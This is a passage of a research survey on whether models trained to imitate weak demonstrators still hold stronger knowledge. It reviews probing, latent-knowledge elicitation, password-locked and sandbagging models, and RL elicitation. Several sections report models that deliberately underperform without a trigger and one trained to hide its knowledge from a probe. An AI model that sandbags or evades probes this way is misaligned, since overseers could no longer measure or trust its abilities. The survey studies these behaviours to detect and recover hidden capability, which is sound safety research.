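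The student model in these experiments already has knowledge from a huge amount of other data. Its success is therefore evidence that stronger behavior can come from that data, but not that predicting a weak demonstrator's mistakes produces it.

People's mistakes may also be easier for a language model to copy than a small model's. OpenAI's student models had spent pretraining predicting what people write, but had never been trained to imitate small language models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a model supervised by people might predict what those people would say, and that their results may therefore be too optimistic. They suggest checking this by having third-graders supervise the strongest models. If the models copied the children's misconceptions much more than they copied equally frequent errors by a small model, the high PGRs would depend on the supervisor being a small model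 rather than a person.

The amount of training also matters. The OpenAI students saw their weak labels for only a few passes, and some would have done better with fewer. An imitator such as Maia-2 trains until it closely reproduces people's mistakes, so it may play no better than they do even if its activations contain the better move. PGR measures only the student's answers, so to detect that knowledge, researchers have to look inside a model that gives the wrong answer.

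## Probes on language models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers have trained language models to give wrong answers and can often still read the right ones by probing the models' activations. But an ordinary probe learns from correct labels, and people would most like to use probes on questions they can't answer themselves. Finding the right answers without those labels is much harder.

### Reporting what a person would believe

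*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. A predictor that forecasts the picture correctly would presumably have to represent the tampering somewhere. The researchers want to add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

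People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters could fit those answers. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If the people labeling the data make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so they have the same loss. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reveals it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

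A reporter trained on human labels therefore imitates the labelers, who are its weak demonstrators. The predictor instead learns from what the camera records, so Christiano and colleagues can assume that the knowledge exists and ask only how to extract it. That assumption may not hold for a model that has learned only from weak demonstrators.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one proposed remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator answers that the diamond is safe after every convincing video, while a direct translator sometimes answers yes and sometimes no. But a human simulator could get the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the scenarios that fit the video, so that its answers vary without tracking what happened.

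### Models that err only for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can identify the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each question came with a name, and the models learned to answer correctly if the name was Alice and to follow a rule that often gives the wrong answer if it was Bob.

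The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the right answers to Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

The best probe used the model's activations on the question followed by each of the two possible answers. It recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best one still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. The gap ran from 0.53, for a probe trained to predict Bob's own answers, to 0.87, for a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

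Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, some of them followed the model's output and gave Bob's answer to Bob's questions. Probes that track the right answer and probes that track the output fit the training data equally well, because the model answers Alice's questions correctly. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe comes close to its best performance on its own training context, which can be found without correct answers to Bob's questions.

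Bob's rules also provide a test of why the right answers survive. The table shows the share of the gap that a simple linear probe recovered in the harder test:

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is east of Greenwich | 90% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" | 83% |
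| Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | 82% |
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | 74% |

Only the rule for sums, among these four, requires the right answer. A model has to work out something equivalent to 42 to accept 52 as Bob's version of 17 + 25. The other rules are shortcuts that a model can follow without knowing the truth, yet the probes recovered at least as much of the truth in those cases. So the need to predict Bob's mistakes can't be the main reason the models still represent the right answers.

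A more likely reason the models still compute the right answers is that the fine-tuning that taught them Bob's errors also trained them to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, so they had to keep that ability. Most of the knowledge probably came from pretraining. Maia-2 similarly learned from experts and beginners together. A model fine-tuned only on Bob's answers would have no such reason to keep computing the right ones, and comparing it with the original quirky model would show how much of this ability Alice's half of the data preserves.

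Word order may also help the probes on sums, because the name comes after the equation. The model has to process the equation before it has any information about who is answering, much as Maia-2 processes the board before the rating. But the name comes first in the other three tasks, so word order can't explain those results.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

Wrong examples in a prompt can lead a model to imitate mistakes without any fine-tuning. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 language models up to 40 labeled examples of a classification task, followed by a new case to classify. In one version all the labels were correct, and in another the researchers swapped them consistently, so that, for example, positive reviews were always labeled "negative". Most of the models had only been pretrained, and none had learned to answer correctly for one name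 and wrongly for another.

GPT-J was right 65.5% of the time on average across 14 datasets when given correct examples, and 37.4% of the time when the examples had swapped labels. The researchers then passed its intermediate activations through its own readout, as others did with the chess network Leela. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

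Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its accuracy with wrong examples to 47.7%. The middle layers therefore contained better answers than the output, but stopping there recovered only 37% of the lost accuracy. The gain was much smaller in two other models, at 2.7 percentage points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the copying to particular attention heads in the later layers. These heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case and make those labels more likely. Setting the output of five such heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Disabling five random heads barely helped. The researchers picked the heads using only a toy dataset about plants, sports and animals, then tested the effect of disabling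 them on 14 real datasets.

To test whether the model treats a swapped label as a code word with a new meaning, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset. Stopping early then no longer gave better-than-random accuracy, so the middle layers' advantage depended on what the labels normally mean.

This is better evidence that the model represents the right answer in a usable form than a successful probe would be, because the model's own readout can decode that answer from the intermediate state. It also suggests that imitation can work by changing, in later layers, an answer the model has already begun to form. But these models imitate mistakes in their prompts, after pretraining on a great deal of correct text. A network that learns a demonstrator's mistakes during training could also encode them in its early layers.

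### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find right answers inside a model without using any labels, partly because they worried that models trained to imitate people would reproduce people's errors. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

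CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". A linear probe reads the model's activations for both. Let p⁺ be the probability it gives to the "Yes" text being true, and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about one. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero, so the probe can't minimize the loss by giving 0.5 to every text. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

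Before training the probe, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could learn which word comes last. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers is true, so for the evaluation they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Most of the other models weren't misled, so this part of the evidence depends mainly on UnifiedQA.

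### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. A probe has a loss of exactly zero if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations and easy for the probe to learn.

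To test this, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS and two other label-free methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods detected her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

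In another experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice classifying texts by topic and giving wrong answers only when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion of the new text to be classified. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, while the other label-free methods mostly still gave the right one.

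This is a serious problem for research on weak demonstrators because a model that predicts a demonstrator well might represent the demonstrator's beliefs, which can be as consistent as the truth. A label-free method could then find those beliefs, and researchers could mistake them for the model's knowledge, as with the human simulator.

Burns suggested in an earlier essay that only a few features would look this much like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because they expect a model that predicts internet text to benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

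*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) clusters the activations and normalizes them within each cluster. This is meant to remove distractions, such as the added words, before the search begins. It should work best when a distraction divides the texts into clear groups. A demonstrator's beliefs would be harder to remove because they agree with the truth most of the time.

The evidence from the quirky models is mixed. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions, the probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they recovered only 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, compared with 75% for the best probe trained with labels. When trained on all the questions, including Bob's, CCS recovered just 15%. Label-free methods are meant for this second setting, because they can train on hard questions without needing labels for them.

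### Recognizing the right option

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to avoid distracting features by comparing the possible answers to a single question. The idea comes from a police technique that shows suspects the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. With a language model, the method takes the activation at the last word of each option. On questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it computes

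w = average of (activation for the right option − mean activation for the wrong options)

For a new question, the method picks the option whose activation points furthest in the direction w. A word such as "Banana" in the question affects all the options, so most of its effect should cancel out.

Dingeto uses four options because, if a model always gives the wrong answer to a question with two options, a probe can read that answer and reverse it. One probe of this kind scored 0.985 but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. The four-option method passed the same test.

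The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B. Some versions of the model had learned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger or password. Another had gone through unlearning meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

| Version of the model | Right option picked | Picked on questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| More natural "imitate-weak" version, on questions it answered wrongly | 63% | 34% |
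| Answers wrongly without a password, built by other researchers | 93% | About 30% |
| After unlearning | 39% | 35% |

The "imitate-weak" version is the closest to a model that copies a weak demonstrator, and the right answer was harder to read from it. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 52–74%), but even the low end is well above the rate for questions the model doesn't know. Like the quirky models, this version learned to answer correctly under some conditions. Results from the unlearned model suggest that some kinds of further training remove the right answers.

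Dingeto's comparison between options doesn't fully solve the problem of the human simulator. The direction w comes from questions with known answers, where the true option is usually also the one a well-informed person would choose, so either property could produce the results in the table. Separating the two requires questions that informed people get wrong and another way to establish the right answers, such as a chess engine for chess moves.

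### Whether truth probes transfer

Most of these methods train a probe in one setting and use it in another, so they depend on the model representing truth similarly in both. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes generally fail on tasks they weren't trained on, although probes for three sets of factual questions did transfer to one another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, finds that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements judged answers to MMLU, a broad exam-style test, better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

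*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps reconcile these results. In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on those five types. Probes trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28, so they usually ranked false statements above true ones. But a probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, so a general truth direction can exist even when a probe trained on one kind of data misses it.

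The same study found that probes transferred between sycophantic lies and the other types of truth much better in models that had only been pretrained than in chat models. Later training had apparently separated sycophantic lies from other falsehoods in the models' representations. Fine-tuning a model to copy a weak demonstrator might have a similar effect, and a truth probe trained on the original model could then fail even if the fine-tuned model still represented the right answers.

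A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 were wrong almost every time, while those from the middle layers were accurate. The early layers may encode only that "Paris" and "France" belong together, so a probe there would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. High accuracy on the training task doesn't reveal this mistake.

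### How much the output already contains

An earlier finding by Gekhman and colleagues about hidden factual knowledge suggests that probes can read a good deal of information that a model's output probabilities don't contain. In one example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. When they asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, Gemma gave "True" a probability of 98%, but it also gave "True" 98% for the wrong answer "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones.

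Using this knowledge is harder than detecting it. When the researchers had three models produce 1,000 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also added the correct answer to the list whenever the model hadn't produced it, but in practice that requires already knowing the answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures that weren't in its training data.

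But the model's output scores were also informative. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but its lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by that lead gave an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without any access to the activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about the same amount, mostly by removing the bias toward "yes".

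The probe's advantage over the output scores was even smaller in larger models:

| Model | AUROC of the output scores | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe succeeded partly because many of the false conclusions were implausible on their own. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still judge the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817. They therefore built a second task, in which the model checks where an ant ends up after moving around a grid, and the stated position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. On short paths, the small model's probe reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the model's output scores, so more of the information was missing from the output than in the logic task. On longer paths, both were close to chance.

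Villuri and colleagues' threshold can't explain the results for obscure facts, because Gekhman and colleagues compared how well each method ranks the answers to a question, and moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. The difference probably has more to do with the tasks. The logic problems supply all the necessary information in the prompt, while questions about record labels or bus manufacturers depend on facts that may appear only a few times in the training data. The models had also produced the wrong answers to the factual questions themselves, which should make those answers hard to reject using output probabilities.

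A single threshold also wouldn't correct the answers of a model that imitates particular mistakes, because such a model answers yes to some false statements and no to some true ones. The comparison with output scores is still necessary, because the model can give the right answer a high probability even when its top choice is wrong.

When models write out their answers, researchers also need to compare probes with predictions based on the text alone. Villuri and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write its own conclusions and used ten visible features of its answers, such as length and format, to predict which were correct. Predictions from these features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The model often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text.

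### Readable information that a model may not use

Even when a probe finds the right answer, the model may not have computed or used it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes that recovered the correct result of an arithmetic problem even when the model gave a wrong one. The paper points out that the probes might be reading the two numbers from the activations and learning to do the arithmetic themselves.

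*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check for a related problem. Researchers shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. If the probe still does well, it has enough capacity to memorize labels, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence about the model. This check doesn't rule out a probe that computes the answer from other information, since such a probe would also fail on random labels.

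Some studies probe for the right answer in cases where the model gets it wrong. In a task with about 50 possible values, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on the final layer picked the correct value in 73.9% of the trials the model had answered incorrectly. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". A probe trained on errors could also learn to correct the model's typical mistakes, though the activations would still need to contain enough information to do so.

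Two equally accurate probes can find directions that differ greatly in how much they affect a model's answers. Mallen and colleagues built one probe by logistic regression and another by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. On Bob's hard questions, the probes recovered 68% and 69% of the gap. But changing the activations along the second probe's direction affected the models' answers far more than changing them along the first's.

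Dingeto also tested whether the direction w influences Gemma's answers. Adding w to the activations for a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Strengthening w can therefore affect the model's answers, but removing it didn't establish that the model needs w to answer correctly.

Failing to find the right answer with a probe also proves little, because the model may still know it. Dingeto trained another model to hide its knowledge from the probe, and the probe then did no better than it did on questions the model didn't know. The model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given the trigger. An imitator is unlikely to hide its knowledge this way, because ordinary imitation training doesn't reward evading probes. But the right answer could still be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

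## Recovering the stronger behavior, and telling recovery from teaching

Getting a model's best work requires the model itself to give the right answer, so an answer that only a probe can read is of little use. People who test models also need to know how much ability a little more training would bring out. To study this, researchers have built models whose hidden ability they know in advance.

### Models that need a password

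In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned strong language models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming problems, the strong model was a version of Deepseek with 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, with 1 billion. The password works roughly like a high rating setting in Maia-2. The researchers then tried to get the good answers back without the password. They could measure the model's full ability by adding the password, so they knew how much there was to recover.

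On math problems, prompting helped only when the prompt included a close variant of the password. Other guesses at the password, up to ten solved examples, and two simple tricks that people use to get around a model's training didn't help. Anyone who had tested these models by prompting alone would have measured roughly the weak model's ability.

Further training worked much better, depending on what the researchers had to train on:

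| Training, without the password | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| A few correct demonstrations | Nearly everything on programming and math, and often most of it from one demonstration. Exam questions took a few hundred. Recovery was incomplete for explaining bugs in code. |
| Demonstrations by Llama-7B, a mediocre model | More than Llama-7B's own ability, but often far less than the full ability, however many demonstrations they used |
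| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | Most of the ability on programming and explaining bugs if the imitated model was good enough, but much less on math when that model was Pythia-1B |

The exam questions probably took more examples because each answer is a single choice, which carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorize. The shortfall on explaining bugs came from the demonstrations. The locked model had trouble imitating the reference explanations, but it recovered nearly all of its ability when the researchers trained it on the strong model's own explanations.

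The locked model probably copied only some of Llama-7B's mistakes, like a strong student trained on weak labels. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this matters for safety tests. Anthropic had measured some of Claude 3's dangerous abilities after training it on an earlier Claude model's answers, and such a test may underestimate the newer model's abilities.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to judge answers. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This method can only reinforce good answers that the model already sometimes produces. A model that solves one problem in 100 will produce about six correct solutions in 640 attempts, but one that solves one in 10,000 has a 94% chance of producing none. Pythia-1B is very bad at math, so a model trained to imitate it rarely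 produced answers worth reinforcing, even though the imitating model could solve many of the problems when given the password. Models that had learned to output random text when the password was missing didn't recover either. Reinforcement learning got a much better start when the researchers first trained the model on just 16 answers from a somewhat better model.

The recovery also spread to problems that the demonstrations didn't cover. Demonstrations from one area of math restored the ability in the others, and a model locked on both programming and math improved on both after demonstrations of only one. This usually worked even when each area had its own password. A few hundred programs can't teach a model much math, so the training seems to have weakened a general tendency to imitate the weak model.

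### Why other imitators may be harder to recover

The locked models already had their abilities before they learned to imitate the weak model, and that training also had them practice the strong behavior whenever the password appeared. A model that has learned only from weak demonstrators has had neither the earlier ability nor the practice.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much the order of training matters by training small networks to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. The strong behavior was to apply all 32 functions correctly, while the weak behavior was to leave the numbers unchanged for half of the functions. Some networks learned the strong behavior first and the lock later. Others learned both together from random weights, as Maia-2 did, and took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still not many. But these networks had also seen the strong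 behavior in training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a network that never had.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored the full performance of every locked model they tested by training it on a single correct demonstration. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't holding back, so improvement alone doesn't show that a model was hiding ability. They also warn that performance may be easier to restore in locked models than in models that underperform for other reasons. Even so, training on a few correct demonstrations remains the most widely used recovery method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

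### What pretrained models can already solve

An ordinary pretrained model has learned to imitate people's writing, including their mistakes, though nobody has locked it. Developers often improve such a model's math and programming with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In 2025, researchers began to debate whether this training adds ability or only brings out what the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already do.

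Much of the debate relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four:

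| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in math, programming and image-based problems. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a math test set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

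With that many attempts, a model may get some math answers right by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, without giving it new ones. By contrast, training a model on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger demonstrator, let it solve more problems than its base model, whether it had few attempts or many.

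But a high pass@k is limited evidence of knowledge, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may not be able to identify the correct attempt. Someone needs a way to check all the attempts to get the answer.

### Better answers without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much better answers from base models without training them or checking their answers. Their method samples complete answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the model, which makes likely answers even more likely.

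A low temperature has a similar effect, but it works one token at a time. In the earlier ChessFormer example, this led the model to play a knight move even though e4 was the most popular. Comparing complete answers avoids that problem.

A model can't list every possible answer to a math problem, so Karan and Du approximate the new probabilities. The model writes part of an answer, then rewrites everything after a random point. The method keeps either the old or the new version, based on the probability the model assigns to each version and how likely the model was to propose each one. Repeating this as the answer grows takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

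The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math, solved with a single final answer. The reinforcement learning used only math problems.

| Method | Competition math | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
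| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On math, the sampling method gained 25.2 percentage points, compared with 28.9 from reinforcement learning, so most of the reinforcement learning gain didn't require new knowledge. Lowering the temperature alone gained 19.4 points. With many attempts, the sampling method solved more problems than the reinforcement-learned model and about as many as the base model.

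The comparison is less convincing for another of their models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Reinforcement learning barely improved its math score, from 40.0% to 40.6%, and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating that training run is weak evidence of what good training could achieve. Later work hasn't broadened the evidence much. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) tests another version of the method on the same three models and the same three sets of problems.

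Like a vote among chess players, the method removes scattered mistakes but reinforces shared ones.

### Replies in 2026

Some later results support the view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model through 13 stages of training. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Probes for mistakes in a chain of reasoning were about equally accurate at every stage, so training doesn't seem to have improved the model's internal representation of such mistakes. But the first-attempt gain was small, so there was little change for the probes to detect. The share solved in 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the knowledge was already there. The initial 94.5% is good evidence for that, but the increase could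 equally come from new knowledge.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning adds ability. During ordinary training, models began to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, while losing the ability to solve others.

Part of that gain may be due to chance. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It would then have a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts, without any training. A second experiment is harder to explain by chance. After training only on problems it had failed in all eight practice attempts, the model solved more of all the test problems within 256 attempts each than the base model did.

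*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It finds that training mostly reuses what the base model already represents, so performance improves most on easy problems. Learning to solve hard problems can extend what the model can do, but makes it forget how to solve some easier ones. Whether pass@k rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that training is riskiest for problems the base model rarely solves, because a limited number of attempts may contain no correct solution to reinforce.

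The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that if a model never produces a correct answer, this kind of training has no correct answers to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gets around this by having a teacher help the model with problems at or just beyond its limit, then using reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. Models trained this way solved more problems, both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts. The teacher is a source of knowledge that the base model didn't have, so this is at least partly teaching.

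A pretrained model's best answers are often much better than its ordinary ones, and users can close much of that gap without teaching the model anything. The experiments don't show where the better answers came from. Text by experts is the obvious source, and none of these base models had learned only from people who are bad at math.

### Separating recovery from teaching

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that neither the size of an improvement nor the type of training shows whether an ability is new. Demonstrations can teach a model new abilities, and reinforcement learning can bring out what it already knows.

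For facts, there is a fairly clean way to tell recovery from teaching. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had lost through unlearning, then tested them on other lost facts that nobody could infer from the first ones. For instance, knowing the year of one historical event usually doesn't reveal the year of another, so a model that gets the other dates right must still have stored them.

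The researchers used about 630 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. On facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model was after the same retraining. As a control, they also used invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never learned these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test after training on other birthdays, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The study of simulated Python novices had no such control.

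In another experiment, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. As with Maia-2's retrained readout, information remained in the earlier layers after the later layers changed how they used it.

Skills are harder to test than facts, because learning to solve one problem can help with the next. A convincing test must use few training examples, include problems of a kind the training didn't cover, and compare the model with a control that gets the same training but lacks the knowledge.

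Suppose a chess network has learned from players of all levels and is set to play like a beginner. The control is a network of the same design that has learned only from beginners. Researchers retrain both on 20 solved positions with knight forks, then test them on new forks and on pins. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Network | Best moves before retraining, forks and pins | New forks after retraining | Pins after retraining |
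|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from all levels | 15% | 70% | 60% |
| Learned only from beginners | 15% | 40% | 17% |

The first network gains 55 percentage points on forks, but the control gains 25, so the 20 examples can teach a good deal about forks to a network that had no strong players to learn from. On pins, which the examples did not include, the first network gains 45 points and the control gains 2, so most of the first network's improvement on pins must depend on something it had already learned. If the first network had reached 42% on forks and 18% on pins, teaching would explain nearly all of its improvement.

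A result of 70% on forks and 17% on pins would be harder to interpret. The network might have learned about forks before seeing the examples, or it might just learn about them faster because it represents the board better. Varying the number of examples would help distinguish these two explanations. If one example improves performance almost as much as 20, the network probably already had the skill.

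### Measuring how much the training had to supply

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the idea of needing few examples into a measure. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the fully trained model:

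EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

Here n is the number of examples, and EDL stands for excess description length. If the losses are in bits, EDL estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model learned from the examples.

Two models might both start with a loss of 2 bits per question, the same as guessing among four options, and end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. If one of them reaches 0.2 bits after a single example, its EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. If the other improves steadily throughout, its loss averages 1.1 bits, and its EDL is 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits. The second model had to learn 500 times as much, even though the two models' losses are identical before and after training.

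One example can be enough if the model only has to find out which of its abilities to use. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration shows which kind of answer people want. The information gained per example falls from the start when a model already has the ability, but may rise at first when it has to learn it, because the early examples become more useful once the model has seen enough of the others. An early drop can also mean that the model is only learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

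*Bits That Count* tests EDL on real language models and finds that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100. This is close to a proper control, because the researchers know which model has the skill. When the labels were randomly shuffled, EDL fell to nearly zero.

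*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trainable parameters instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny part of a language model and too few to store much new knowledge.

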